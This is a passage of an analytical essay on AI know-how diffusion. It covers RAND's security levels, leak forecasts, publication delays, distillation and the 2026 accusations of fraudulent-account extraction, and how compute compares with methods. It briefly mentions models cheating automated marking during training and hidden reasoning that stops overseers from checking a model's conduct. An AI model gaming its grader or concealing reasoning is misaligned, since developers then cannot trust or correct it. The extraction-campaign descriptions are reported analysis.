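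RAND's researchers see no strong relation between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to keep secret. Their example is the transformer, which was enormously valuable and short enough to explain in conversation. A model's weights are easier to protect because their owner can keep the file on a few guarded servers and watch for large transfers.

But the ideas that leak most easily also leave the most work to the recipient. Collins's laser builders failed even though they had the right diagram. A sentence overheard at a party helps most when the company that hears it already has nearly everything else it needs, including the computing power.

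### Five levels of protection

RAND describes five security levels. Each is meant to stop a stronger attacker than the level below it, and includes that level's measures. The costs are described in words because RAND did not estimate them in money.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Main changes | Cost to the research organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | Basic computer security | Very little |
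| 2 | A capable professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Sensitive work goes only to teams that need it; staff training and exit procedures | Low |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1m, or an insider | Formal compartments, labelled documents, monitoring of staff, no personal devices for research | Noticeable limits on how people work |
| 4 | A hundred specialists with a year, up to $10m and a state behind them | Isolated networks, strict travel rules, review of publications, remote work only from approved places | A different way of running the organisation, with long preparation |
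| 5 | A thousand leading specialists with years and up to $1bn | Vetted staff, no remote work, guarded and isolated buildings, living quarters on site | Severe; security comes before convenience even when systems are down |

Level 3 is the first that RAND designed to guard against insiders like Ding. RAND thinks leading AI companies could probably begin implementing levels 1 to 3 now, and compares level 3 with what defence contractors already do. Level 5 might be impossible without government help.

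Most of the burden comes from dividing the secret into compartments so that each person has access to only part of it. At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, although AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. Level 4 prohibits AI coding assistants that run on outside computers. A company that builds such assistants could presumably run its own inside the secure area, but it would have to prevent them from passing information between compartments.

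The specialists largely agreed on security levels 1 and 2. At higher levels, those with a background in intelligence mostly considered expensive physical protection essential against a hostile state, while some cybersecurity specialists doubted it was worth the money. Few disputed that strict security would be more effective or that it would be burdensome. They disagreed about whether the secrets justified the burden, and RAND takes no position on that.

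### Aschenbrenner's forecast

In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that American AI laboratories were guarding the country's most important secrets about as well as an ordinary start-up would. He wrote that thousands of people had access to these secrets, with hardly any background checks.

He expected better methods to make training about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a two-year lead in methods is worth ten times as much computing power, and a four-year lead a hundred times. He also thought that developers were running out of text to train on and would need a new approach, probably involving reinforcement learning and synthetic data. They were developing that approach at the time. A thief would therefore want the ideas behind artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most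 of the intellectual work people do, years before there was an AGI file to steal.

Until about 2022, he argued, secrecy would have made little difference, because the laboratories published nearly everything. Now that they had stopped, a few American companies could get years ahead if they kept their methods secret. He thought this was possible, since only dozens of people need the full details of any one breakthrough. Trading firms keep their formulas secret even though an employee could give them away in an hour.

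Some invented numbers show why he cared about the size of the group. If each of *n* people has an independent chance *p* of leaking a secret in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* at one in a thousand, the chance of a leak is 86 per cent if 2,000 people know the idea and 5 per cent if 50 do. This is a strong argument for using compartments to defend against theft. Compartments help much less if staff often change jobs. If a tenth of those 50 people leave for competitors each year, and each tells the new employer the idea, a leak is practically certain. Trading firms have the same weakness, but Aschenbrenner thinks they cope with it.

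He forecast that American laboratories would "leak key AGI breakthroughs" to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, but the forecast is hard to judge because he did not say which breakthroughs would count.

Chinese developers did acquire the kind of method Aschenbrenner had in mind. Seven months after his essays, DeepSeek released R1, a model trained largely by reinforcement learning. But there is no public evidence that DeepSeek used stolen secrets, and there is some evidence that it didn't need them. It had published its training algorithm before the essays appeared. It also tried process reward models and tree search and gave them up, which looks more like searching for a method than following someone else's plans.

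The court cases don't support Aschenbrenner's forecast. Ding copied documents about supercomputers, one to two years before Aschenbrenner made the forecast. Chhabria saw nothing in the trial evidence to connect the people Ding worked with in China to the Chinese government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The xAI lawsuit was between two American companies.

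Successful spies rarely end up in court, however, so the absence of a public case is weak evidence that nothing leaked. Aschenbrenner quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed, without offering evidence, that China was already downloading all American AI research every night. If he was right, Chinese companies with enough chips should have been able to follow in about three months, the time a training run takes. They have generally taken longer, but a shortage of chips could explain the delay.

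A related prediction by Aschenbrenner did worse. He expected American developers to pull far ahead of open models unless their secrets leaked immediately, but the best open models have stayed four to eight months behind since late 2025. He could reply that constant leakage explains this, but rediscovery could explain it too, and for reasoning models the published record better supports rediscovery.

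### Publishing less, or later

A company that cannot prevent leaks can still choose what it publishes. An earlier example comes from nuclear physics. In autumn 1940 Enrico Fermi found that graphite might work in a nuclear reactor, and Leo Szilard talked him out of publishing the measurements. Early in 1941 Walther Bothe, working in Heidelberg, wrongly concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons. He had no American figure to check against, and the German project turned to heavy water. *Situational Awareness* says this mistake doomed the German bomb. That seems too strong, given how much smaller the German effort was, but withholding the result did help keep a rival on the wrong approach.

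AI companies have mostly tried delaying publication. Cottier estimates that the GPT-3 paper came out four months later, and the Gopher paper nine months later, than if the companies had worked on publication as fast as possible. Both companies seem to have waited partly to postpone wide access to a powerful model. Cottier thinks the delays probably slowed other developers significantly, but he did not estimate by how much.

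It is possible to put a ceiling on the effect. If a company holds back an idea for *d* months, and a rival would have needed *T* months to find it alone, the delay costs that rival at most

min(*d*, *T*).

Cottier thought that without the GPT-3 and scaling-law papers, another developer would have reached the same point about six months after the GPT-3 paper appeared. That is ten months after OpenAI could have published it. OpenAI's four-month delay could therefore have set the quickest rival back four months, and never publishing would have set it back about ten. Slower developers would have been set back further. Gopher's nine-month delay probably mattered less, since the GPT-3 paper had already made the main idea public.

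Delaying publication also tends to slow the strongest competitors least. Published code and settings helped Meta and EleutherAI, but Cottier doubts that they made much difference to Google or DeepMind. Those two mainly needed to learn that models like GPT-3 were useful, which they could have learned from a product launch without any paper. To slow such competitors, a company would have to postpone the product as well and give up the revenue.

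### Hiding the reasoning and choosing the customers

OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning, so rivals lacked full examples of the reasoning they wanted their own models to produce. This barely delayed DeepSeek, which had trained R1-Zero without any such examples. RAND's researchers cite reasoning models as an example of an insight that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer.

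Hiding a model's reasoning is probably a better defence against companies that want to train on the text than against companies that want to find the method. It also hinders honest users, because a researcher who sees only a summary cannot check whether the model's reasoning was sound or whether it considered doing something it shouldn't.

Anthropic went further with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, giving access only to selected customers because it was concerned about the model's skill at hacking. The restriction also left rivals with fewer ways to question the model or collect its answers. Competitors still knew such a model was possible, because Anthropic had announced it and AISI's tests had confirmed the jump in cyber skills. That gave them good reason to look for a way to match it.

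How much time this gained is still unclear. Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models in later cyber tests by AISI and CAISI, but GPT-5.5 had made a similar jump, and Kimi K3 may have lagged simply because the advance was hard. The loss of outside scrutiny is clearer. Three months after the launch, Epoch had still not rated the restricted model. Government testers had access, which partly made up for this, but independent researchers usually have to wait for a public release.

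### What secrecy costs

Aschenbrenner argues that tighter security is worthwhile even if it slows American research by 10 per cent, because keeping 90 per cent of the progress is clearly better than having all of it stolen at once. He adds that a company that takes precautions alone will lose ground to domestic competitors that don't, so he wants every laboratory to accept the same slowdown.

The comparison depends on rivals getting nearly everything by theft. Suppose instead that the leaders make 1 year of progress each year and the followers make 0.9, which is close to what the Epoch scores show for open models. The gap then grows by 0.1 years each year. If security slows the leaders to 0.9, the gap will grow faster than that only if the followers drop below 0.8. The new measures would have to stop leaks that supply more than a ninth of the followers' progress, and nobody knows whether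 leaks supply that much. If the followers get most of their ideas from their own experiments and from one another's papers, the leaders would slow themselves down without gaining anything.

The 10 per cent figure is also only an illustration. Levels 1 and 2 should cost far less, while Levels 4 and 5 could easily cost more, especially if good researchers refuse to work under those conditions. Aschenbrenner expects the government to demand such measures eventually and thinks starting early would hurt less. RAND also favours starting early, because secure buildings and vetting programmes can take years to set up.

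Secrecy rules that stop employees from describing a training method at a conference can also stop them from disclosing a safety problem that outsiders ought to know about. RAND includes protection for whistleblowers at security level 2, but level 4 adds reviews of what staff publish and monitoring for insider risks, which might discourage employees from using that protection. Cottier wants AI know-how to spread more slowly but recognises that this would leave fewer companies in the lead. To compensate, he recommends more scrutiny of those companies and support for safety research outside them.

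Some of the secrets would be safety methods. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind described how to train an AI on people's judgements of which of two behaviours they prefer. Developers later used the technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to make language models more helpful and less likely to produce harmful text. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite it as an insight that a thief could have used in successive generations of models. If its inventors had kept it secret, their competitors would still have built large language models, but those models would probably have been harder to control.

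## Can a rival copy the capability from a system's outputs?

A company that keeps its methods secret still has to send answers to its customers, some of whom may be rivals. A rival can save these answers and train its own model on them, a technique called distillation. The new model can acquire much of the original's behaviour at a small fraction of the original cost, but the rival still won't know how the original developer produced that behaviour.

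### How distillation works

The rival starts with a base model, its own or an open one, and a large set of prompts, such as mathematics problems or programming jobs. It sends the prompts to the teacher, saves the answers and throws away the bad ones. Then it trains the student to predict the saved answers one token at a time, just as a model in pretraining predicts text from the web. The training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

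loss = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ),

where *p*₁ is the probability that the student gives to the first token of the teacher's answer, *p*₂ is the probability it gives to the second token after seeing the first, and so on. The loss falls as the teacher's answer becomes more probable under the student.

Suppose the teacher, partway through an answer, gives "probably" a 70 per cent chance of coming next, "perhaps" 20 per cent and "certainly" 10. It picks "probably", and the saved text contains only that word. If the rival could see all three percentages, it could train the student to match them by reducing

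loss = −(0.7 log *p*(probably) + 0.2 log *p*(perhaps) + 0.1 log *p*(certainly)).

The student's training error is lowest when the percentages it assigns to possible next words equal the teacher's, so each word of an answer also teaches the student about the words the teacher nearly chose. Text alone conveys the same information only on average, over many answers.

When researchers introduced the term "distillation" in 2015, they meant training one model on another's full output probabilities. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, points out that a rival cannot do this through a paid service, because the service does not provide those probabilities. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read them directly. The disputes of 2026 are mostly about closed models, and therefore about training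 on text.

Besides collecting the text, a rival needs good prompts and a suitable teacher model. Lambert says in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that datasets of this kind have typically had about a million prompts, and that good prompts are now often the hardest part to get. The strongest model is often not the best teacher. Teams building the leading fully open datasets have struggled to switch to stronger teachers, and sometimes a smaller model works better for no obvious reason.

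### What the student learns and what its owner doesn't

DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, including several from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Epoch AI lists the scores of four of these students on the 2024 AIME, on MATH (another set of competition problems) and on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions:

| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
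| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came within about 7 points of R1 on AIME, although R1 has 671 billion weights in total, about 21 times as many. The smallest student achieved most of R1's score on MATH but scored nearly two thirds lower than R1 on AIME. It had learned very little on GPQA, where guessing gets 25 per cent.

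Epoch AI classes DeepSeek's distillation as the kind that uses the teacher model's full probabilities. But it also reports that DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each, which sounds like training on the teacher's text. If so, a customer who could see a teacher model's full reasoning could get similar results.

Training Qwen on R1's answers got it to 73 per cent on AIME. Reinforcement learning on the same base model did much worse, reaching 47 per cent for DeepSeek and 50 for the ByteDance and Tsinghua team. But the ByteDance and Tsinghua engineers came away with working code and an understanding of why each fix was necessary, and they could use both on a stronger base model. Someone who had only trained Qwen on R1's answers would have the better model but would not have learned how to make another R1.

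The student learns habits such as checking its work, along with the teacher's style and sometimes its name. Lambert thinks some Chinese models say they are Claude because a model trained to predict another's text picks up its recurring phrases. The teacher's answers do not contain its training data, its training settings, the software that runs and marks millions of attempts, or the failed experiments.

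Imitation alone also doesn't let the student surpass the teacher, because the loss rewards it for writing what the teacher wrote, including the mistakes. A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that models copied in this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this is no longer consistently true, citing the cyber skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.1. Lambert also recalls a time when Claude Sonnet was ahead of Anthropic's larger Opus model, which he attributes largely to good distillation from Opus. A student can surpass its teacher if its developer selects the best answers, combines several teachers or trains it further, but the extra ability then comes from the developer's own work.

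### How much computing it saves

Epoch AI tried to estimate how much computing power a follower saves by training on a stronger model's outputs. Results from models trained on R1's outputs suggest a severalfold saving on GPQA and a hundredfold or greater saving on MATH. Epoch distrusted both figures because they differed so much, so it looked for broader evidence and found two rough indications. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth as many training tokens, but distillation was only part of its training, so sixfold is an upper limit on the saving from distillation. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer weights than the models they were distilled from, and people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time.

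Epoch guesses that distillation cuts the computing needed for a broadly capable model several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Its evidence comes from two cases that measure different quantities, tokens in one and weights in the other, so the estimate could easily be off by a factor of two or three.

The data costs a tiny fraction of what it costs to develop a leading system from scratch. R1's 800,000 examples come to about 4 billion tokens. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) gives a price of $50 per million output tokens for Anthropic's Fable, so that many tokens would cost about $200,000.

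Distilled models may also be less capable than their test scores suggest. Epoch AI warns that a developer can easily tune a student to particular tests. This could be one reason why open models are further behind on private tests than on public ones. Epoch also notes that OpenAI's mini models often do worse at recalling facts, and it would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities.

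### Why copied answers are only a start

Recent models owe much of their skill to reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts. A rival therefore can't copy that stage from another model's saved outputs. Those outputs show one good way to solve a problem, but not which of the habits of the rival's model lead to right or wrong answers.

Copied answers do help this stage begin. Suppose a student solves a certain kind of hard problem once in a thousand attempts. If it writes 16 answers to each problem, the chance that at least one is right is

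1 − 0.999¹⁶ = 1.6 per cent.

In nearly every group all the answers are wrong, and the student learns nothing. If a few thousand copied examples raise its success rate to one in twenty, the chance becomes

1 − 0.95¹⁶ = 56 per cent,

and training can proceed. A developer without a teacher could reach the same 56 per cent by having the original student write about 820 answers to each problem, at roughly 50 times the computing cost. It could then train the student on its own rare successes and repeat the process, needing fewer attempts each time.

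Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, says this second method works perfectly well, though it wastes some computing. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that also trains on other models' outputs, and so has both practical experience and an interest in defending the practice. According to Beren, getting a first success rarely holds developers back. They struggle more to build varied tasks, stop models from cheating the automatic marking, and keep the training stable, and copied text solves none of these problems.

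Lambert agrees that distillation matters less as reinforcement learning grows. He thinks distillation is most useful when a developer enters a field with nothing to start from, such as the advanced physics problems of the CritPt benchmark, on which American companies are far ahead. A teacher model can also contribute to reinforcement learning by inventing tasks or grading the student's answers, but he considers the strongest models too expensive and too erratic as graders to help much.

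### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on the work of American developers, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Suspects DeepSeek of Improving Models through Distillation*. On 23 February Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. It calls distillation legitimate in general but objects to competitors using it without permission.

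A letter from Anthropic dated 10 June added Alibaba, as Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* reports. Lambert estimated that an exchange might contain 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. Applied to all four companies, that gives:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Main targets | Possible tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, replies on politically sensitive subjects | 1.5–4 billion |
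| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agentic work, coding, computer vision | 34–85 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, use of software tools | 130–325 billion |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Agentic work, software engineering, long tasks | 290–720 billion |

Anthropic expressed high confidence in its February attributions. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, notes in its October paper *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that nobody outside the company has verified the counts.

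The US government also began accusing Chinese companies of distillation. On 22 July, six days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the White House official Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop it (Reuters, *China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says*, 2026). In September the National Security Agency, the cyber-defence agency CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It accuses the same four companies, along with StepFun and Z.ai, and calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of their development strategy. At the end of that month OpenAI also accused Moonshot (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

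Alibaba did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the June letter, but the Chinese government has answered on the companies' behalf. In July, China's Ministry of Commerce said that the accusations lacked any actual evidence and ignored how soon Chinese models had followed American ones, and that many American companies distil Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). In September, the ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese firms, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* reports that a foreign ministry spokesperson credited the country's progress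 to self-reliance.

The ministry is right that American companies do this as well. Fortune reports that Thinking Machines, an American company, used Kimi K2.5 to produce early post-training data for its Inkling model. But Moonshot gives K2.5's weights away, whereas Anthropic had barred the Chinese companies from using Claude at all. The point about timing is weaker, because a short interval between releases still leaves time for some copying. Anthropic says it watched MiniMax's campaign in progress, and that MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

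### DeepSeek's account of how it trained R1

According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek pretrained its base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, and did not deliberately add synthetic text. Some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately include such answers in the last phase of pretraining, when the choice of data matters most.

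R1's readable training examples came from R1-Zero, a version that DeepSeek had trained by reinforcement learning alone. The company had R1-Zero write several solutions to each of a few thousand problems and kept the correct, legible ones. Human annotators rewrote some in a more natural style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. In this account, the only models DeepSeek deliberately used to teach R1 to reason were its own.

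This account comes from the accused company, and outsiders can't check it. Even if it is true, DeepSeek may have benefited substantially from OpenAI's models. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* explains that the method needs a base model that already guesses fairly well, and answers from OpenAI's models on the web may have improved the guesses of DeepSeek's base model. But any company that trains on the recent web gets the same help, including DeepSeek's American competitors.

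According to the advisory, however, DeepSeek used twelve American models to train R1 and its predecessor V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. At least eight of the twelve came out after R1's release in January 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025), Grok 4 (July) and GPT-5 (August). The agencies may have meant later updates of DeepSeek's models, but even then GPT-5 came out after the period they give. So the list is poor evidence about how DeepSeek built the original R1.

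### Is distillation the core of these companies' strategy?

The advisory infers from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core. How large that scale is depends on the comparison. MiniMax's estimated 130 to 325 billion tokens are about 1 to 2 per cent of the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used to pretrain V3, but many times the 20 billion in Olmo 3's fine-tuning data. Lambert thinks this much text could meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

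DeepSeek's R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers during its training. That is 35 times the number of exchanges Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, so Claude can't have graded more than a small part of a training run on that scale. Lambert considers DeepSeek's use of Claude negligible. That may go a little too far, since 4 billion tokens were enough to teach the Qwen student models a great deal, but those models were much weaker than DeepSeek's own.

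The companies' results don't match their exchange counts either. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was the best open model when it came out in January 2026, although Anthropic attributed nearly four times as many exchanges to MiniMax as to Moonshot. Z.ai, which doesn't appear in Anthropic's figures, took the lead in April. This is weak evidence, because Anthropic could count only the traffic it detected, and the advisory says Z.ai was collecting answers from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus.

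Epoch AI found that two followers, MiniMax and Z.ai, still use much more computing for experiments than for their final training runs, which suggests that copying has not replaced research. It also found that, compared with the frontier, MiniMax devotes a larger share of its computing to final training, as one would expect of a company that learns from others, but Z.ai does not. Epoch AI calls the evidence inconclusive because it has only three data points.

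SCSP warns that "convergence does not establish causation", and the timing in its own chart supports this. On Epoch's index, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November 2025. The advisory dates the campaigns from "at least late 2024", so most of the period in which the gap narrowed came before them. The gap then widened while, according to Anthropic, the campaigns were intensifying. Copying may still have helped, since faster progress by the leaders could have hidden its benefit, and earlier campaigns may have gone unnoticed. SCSP's caution is more persuasive because it wants stronger protection for American models.

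Kimi K3 is the most contested case. The agencies say Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Fable 5 to train it, while Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had any impact. Fable 5 had been available for at most seven weeks when Moonshot announced K3, which is too short for a pretraining run but long enough to add some examples in post-training. Moonshot could therefore have used Fable 5 even if most of K3's ability came from elsewhere. The day after Kratsios's accusation, Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that researchers saw no evidence for it and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

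The agencies may know more than they published, but some of what they published is careless. Their list of the models whose outputs Moonshot trained on includes GPT-3, which dates from 2020 and would be a strange choice, and gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download.

Epoch AI mentions some evidence that does not depend on the accusers. Analysts compare the words and phrases that each model overuses and use them to draw a kind of family tree. One such tree suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's. Epoch is unsure how much weight to give this, partly because others have suggested that Anthropic's models may have learned from DeepSeek's.

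The evidence supports a weaker claim than the advisory's. Several Chinese companies probably trained on large quantities of American models' outputs, and this probably helped them most in coding and agentic work, which Anthropic says they targeted. The evidence does not show that they would have had little capability without those outputs. Anthropic says only that their progress depends "in significant part" on what they extracted.

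### What happens when access ends

Owners can limit distillation by offering their best models only to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Lambert thinks that it would be nearly impossible to stop rivals from copying a model that outside developers can pay to use, and that no leading company will soon stop selling that access. If access did end, a rival would keep the models it had already trained but would have to build the next one without help from the owner's model.

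A rough calculation suggests how much time it would lose. If distillation reduces the computing a follower needs by a factor *k*, and its effective computing power (more chips and better methods combined) grows by a factor *G* each year, then losing distillation sets it back by

log *k* / log *G* years.

If *k* is 3, in line with Epoch's "several-fold", the setback is a year when *G* is 3 and six months when *G* is 9. That is a long delay for companies now four to eight months behind, but it would happen only once. Afterwards they would improve at their old rate, unless that rate had depended on a steady supply of new teacher models.

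Followers could also use other teachers, such as their own earlier models or one another's open ones, which are now good enough that nobody necessarily needs Claude or GPT. They could also pay people. Beren points out that American developers spend billions paying experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning, and calls this distillation from humans. China has plenty of experts who could do the same work. Beren thinks Chinese companies prefer to copy models mainly because it is cheaper and easier. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* similarly expects a temporary setback, worst for the independent companies and milder for firms such as ByteDance and Xiaomi, which have a lot of data from their own products.

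All of these substitutes require a developer that can already run its own post-training. A company that had copied to avoid the hard parts of training would have a good model but little ability to improve it. It would have gained the model without the know-how that Sutskever predicted would spread. DeepSeek had the know-how before Anthropic published its accusations, as R1-Zero shows. The evidence for the others is less direct, but Lambert judges from their published research that Chinese developers are excellent at running reinforcement learning. They seem to have learned how to build such models while also copying some of the results, so test scores alone aren't enough to judge how much they know.

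Distillation would probably help least with the kind of system Sutskever had in mind, an AI that learns on the job as people do. A student model trained on its answers could copy what it had learned so far. But this would not give the student the ability to keep learning, and its developer would still have to work out how to build that.

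## How much is the recipe worth without the computing power?

If a rival had all of a leading developer's code, data and settings, and people who could use them, but only a tenth of the computing power, it could probably rebuild models the leader finished a year or so ago, but not the newest one. How far behind it would stay depends on how much of a model's ability comes from the size of the training run rather than the method, and the evidence on that conflicts.

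### Separating scale from method

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, corrected it for lucky guesses, and estimated the training compute as

compute = 6 × weights × training tokens.

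They then fitted the equation

ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder,

where *y* is the score. The left side is the log-odds of a right answer. The period term captures improvements shared by the whole field, the developer term captures whatever makes one company's models consistently better for their size, and the remainder belongs to the individual model. Ten times as much compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds, which would lift a model from 50 per cent to 69.

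The same number turns any other effect into an equivalent amount of compute:

factor = 10^(effect / 0.789).

At equal compute, models from the last period (July 2024 to March 2025) had log-odds 0.692 higher than models from the first (October 2022 to September 2023). Ten times as much compute raised the log-odds by 0.789, so shared progress had the same effect as using 7.5 times as much compute (10^(0.692/0.789)). Oddly, the effect for the middle period was 0.702, so on these figures all the shared progress had happened by June 2024. Developers may have started keeping their improvements to themselves, or put their best ideas into reasoning models, which the study leaves out.

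Differences between developers were larger. The table converts some of the developer effects in the same way, with small developers as the baseline:

| Developer | Effect on log-odds | Standard error | Equivalent in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.412 | 0.070 | about 61 times |
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 0.086 | about 61 times |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 0.692 | 10 times |
| Anthropic | 0.740 | 0.663 | 9 times |
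| Google | 0.627 | 0.198 | 6 times |
| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 0.224 | 2 times |

The estimates are least precise for the companies whose secrets rivals would most like to have. OpenAI's estimated advantage ranges from 1.4 times to 79 times within one standard error. Mertens and colleagues also include good datasets, engineering skill and teacher models in the developer effect, along with secrets. Some of the measured efficiency may therefore come from distillation, because the student's total excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

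Models from the same company varied almost as much. After allowing for compute and release date, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. Some of these models were built for purposes other than passing exams, but the spread also suggests that a good recipe does not guarantee a good result.

At the frontier, scale mattered far more than these other factors. The best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2 per cent, and the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 84.6, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. Compute grew about 5,000-fold between the two, which by itself would have added 2.9. Shared progress added 0.7 and the difference between the two developers added 0.3, while model-specific factors subtracted 1.3. Mertens and colleagues conclude that scale explains 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier.

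Method mattered much more at lower levels of performance. The compute needed to score 15 per cent fell 50-fold over the period among major developers, and about 8,000-fold if small developers are included. Shared progress and developers' own techniques contributed about equally to the 50-fold drop.

### How far to trust the 80 to 90 per cent

The data end in March 2025 and come mainly from one exam. On a second test, of competition mathematics, scale accounted for a slightly smaller share of frontier performance, about 74 per cent. Mertens and colleagues also excluded ten reasoning models, including o1, because they had no figures for the computing such models use while working out an answer. When the researchers included those models, scale mattered less at the frontier but was still the largest factor.

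The compute figures are a bigger problem. For large closed models, Mertens and colleagues had to rely on a website's estimates, which they call very uncertain. The model-specific loss of 1.3 means that, relative to Llama 2, GPT-4.5 performed as if 43 of every 44 training operations had been wasted. OpenAI may have trained it inefficiently, or the estimate of 4 × 10²⁷ operations may be much too high.

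To guard against this, they repeated the analysis without the website's estimates. The best remaining model was DeepSeek-V3, at 73.2 per cent, and scale still contributed 1.5 to the log-odds, compared with 0.7 from shared progress. But the study's compute figure for V3, about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, is what the formula gives with all 671 billion of the model's weights, and V3 uses only 37 billion of them for each token. With 37 billion, the formula gives about 3 × 10²⁴, one-eighteenth as much and close to Epoch AI's estimate for R1. On that figure, V3 used only about four times as much compute as Llama 2, and scale contributed roughly 0.5 of a total rise of 1.8 in the log-odds.

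A proper correction would require refitting the whole equation, which would also change the 0.789. Still, the check supports the headline result less well than it seems to, and it probably makes DeepSeek look less efficient than it is. The finding that compute matters a great deal is reliable because it appears in every version of the analysis, but 80 to 90 per cent looks too high.

### Why copying ideas doesn't close a tenfold gap

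Epoch AI reaches a similar conclusion about compute by looking at budgets. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. To make up for that gap, the poorer companies would have to gain more from new ideas than the richer ones do. If one developer has 10 units of computing and another has 1, an idea that doubles the efficiency of both leaves them with the equivalent of 20 and 2.

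Spillovers, the benefits that one developer's research gives to others who did not pay for it, reach large developers as well as small ones. OpenAI and Anthropic can read DeepSeek's papers, inspect its open models, and try ideas such as GRPO on far more chips than DeepSeek has. Some researchers leave OpenAI for smaller companies like the French developer Mistral, but others leave universities, which have hardly any computing power, for the largest companies.

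A poorer company might still invent more, because it has a strong reason to save computing power and loses less if a risky design fails in training. But testing ideas also takes chips, and richer companies can afford to hire more of the best people. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI points out that modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI.

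This argument has a gap, because spillovers do not have to be equal. The company that is behind has more to learn, so a free exchange of ideas would help it more. But the exchange would only make the two companies' methods equal, and the difference in chips would remain. Distillation favours the follower, but Epoch AI guesses that it saves less than tenfold. The essay concludes that poorer companies probably can't make up the whole difference, though a breakthrough as large as reasoning models might let them.

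### Old capabilities get cheaper while the leader moves on

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains how developers who lag behind can steadily reach the leaders' earlier levels of performance without closing the gap. The price of any fixed level of performance falls as chips get cheaper and methods improve. Training a program to recognise images with 93 per cent accuracy on the ImageNet test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

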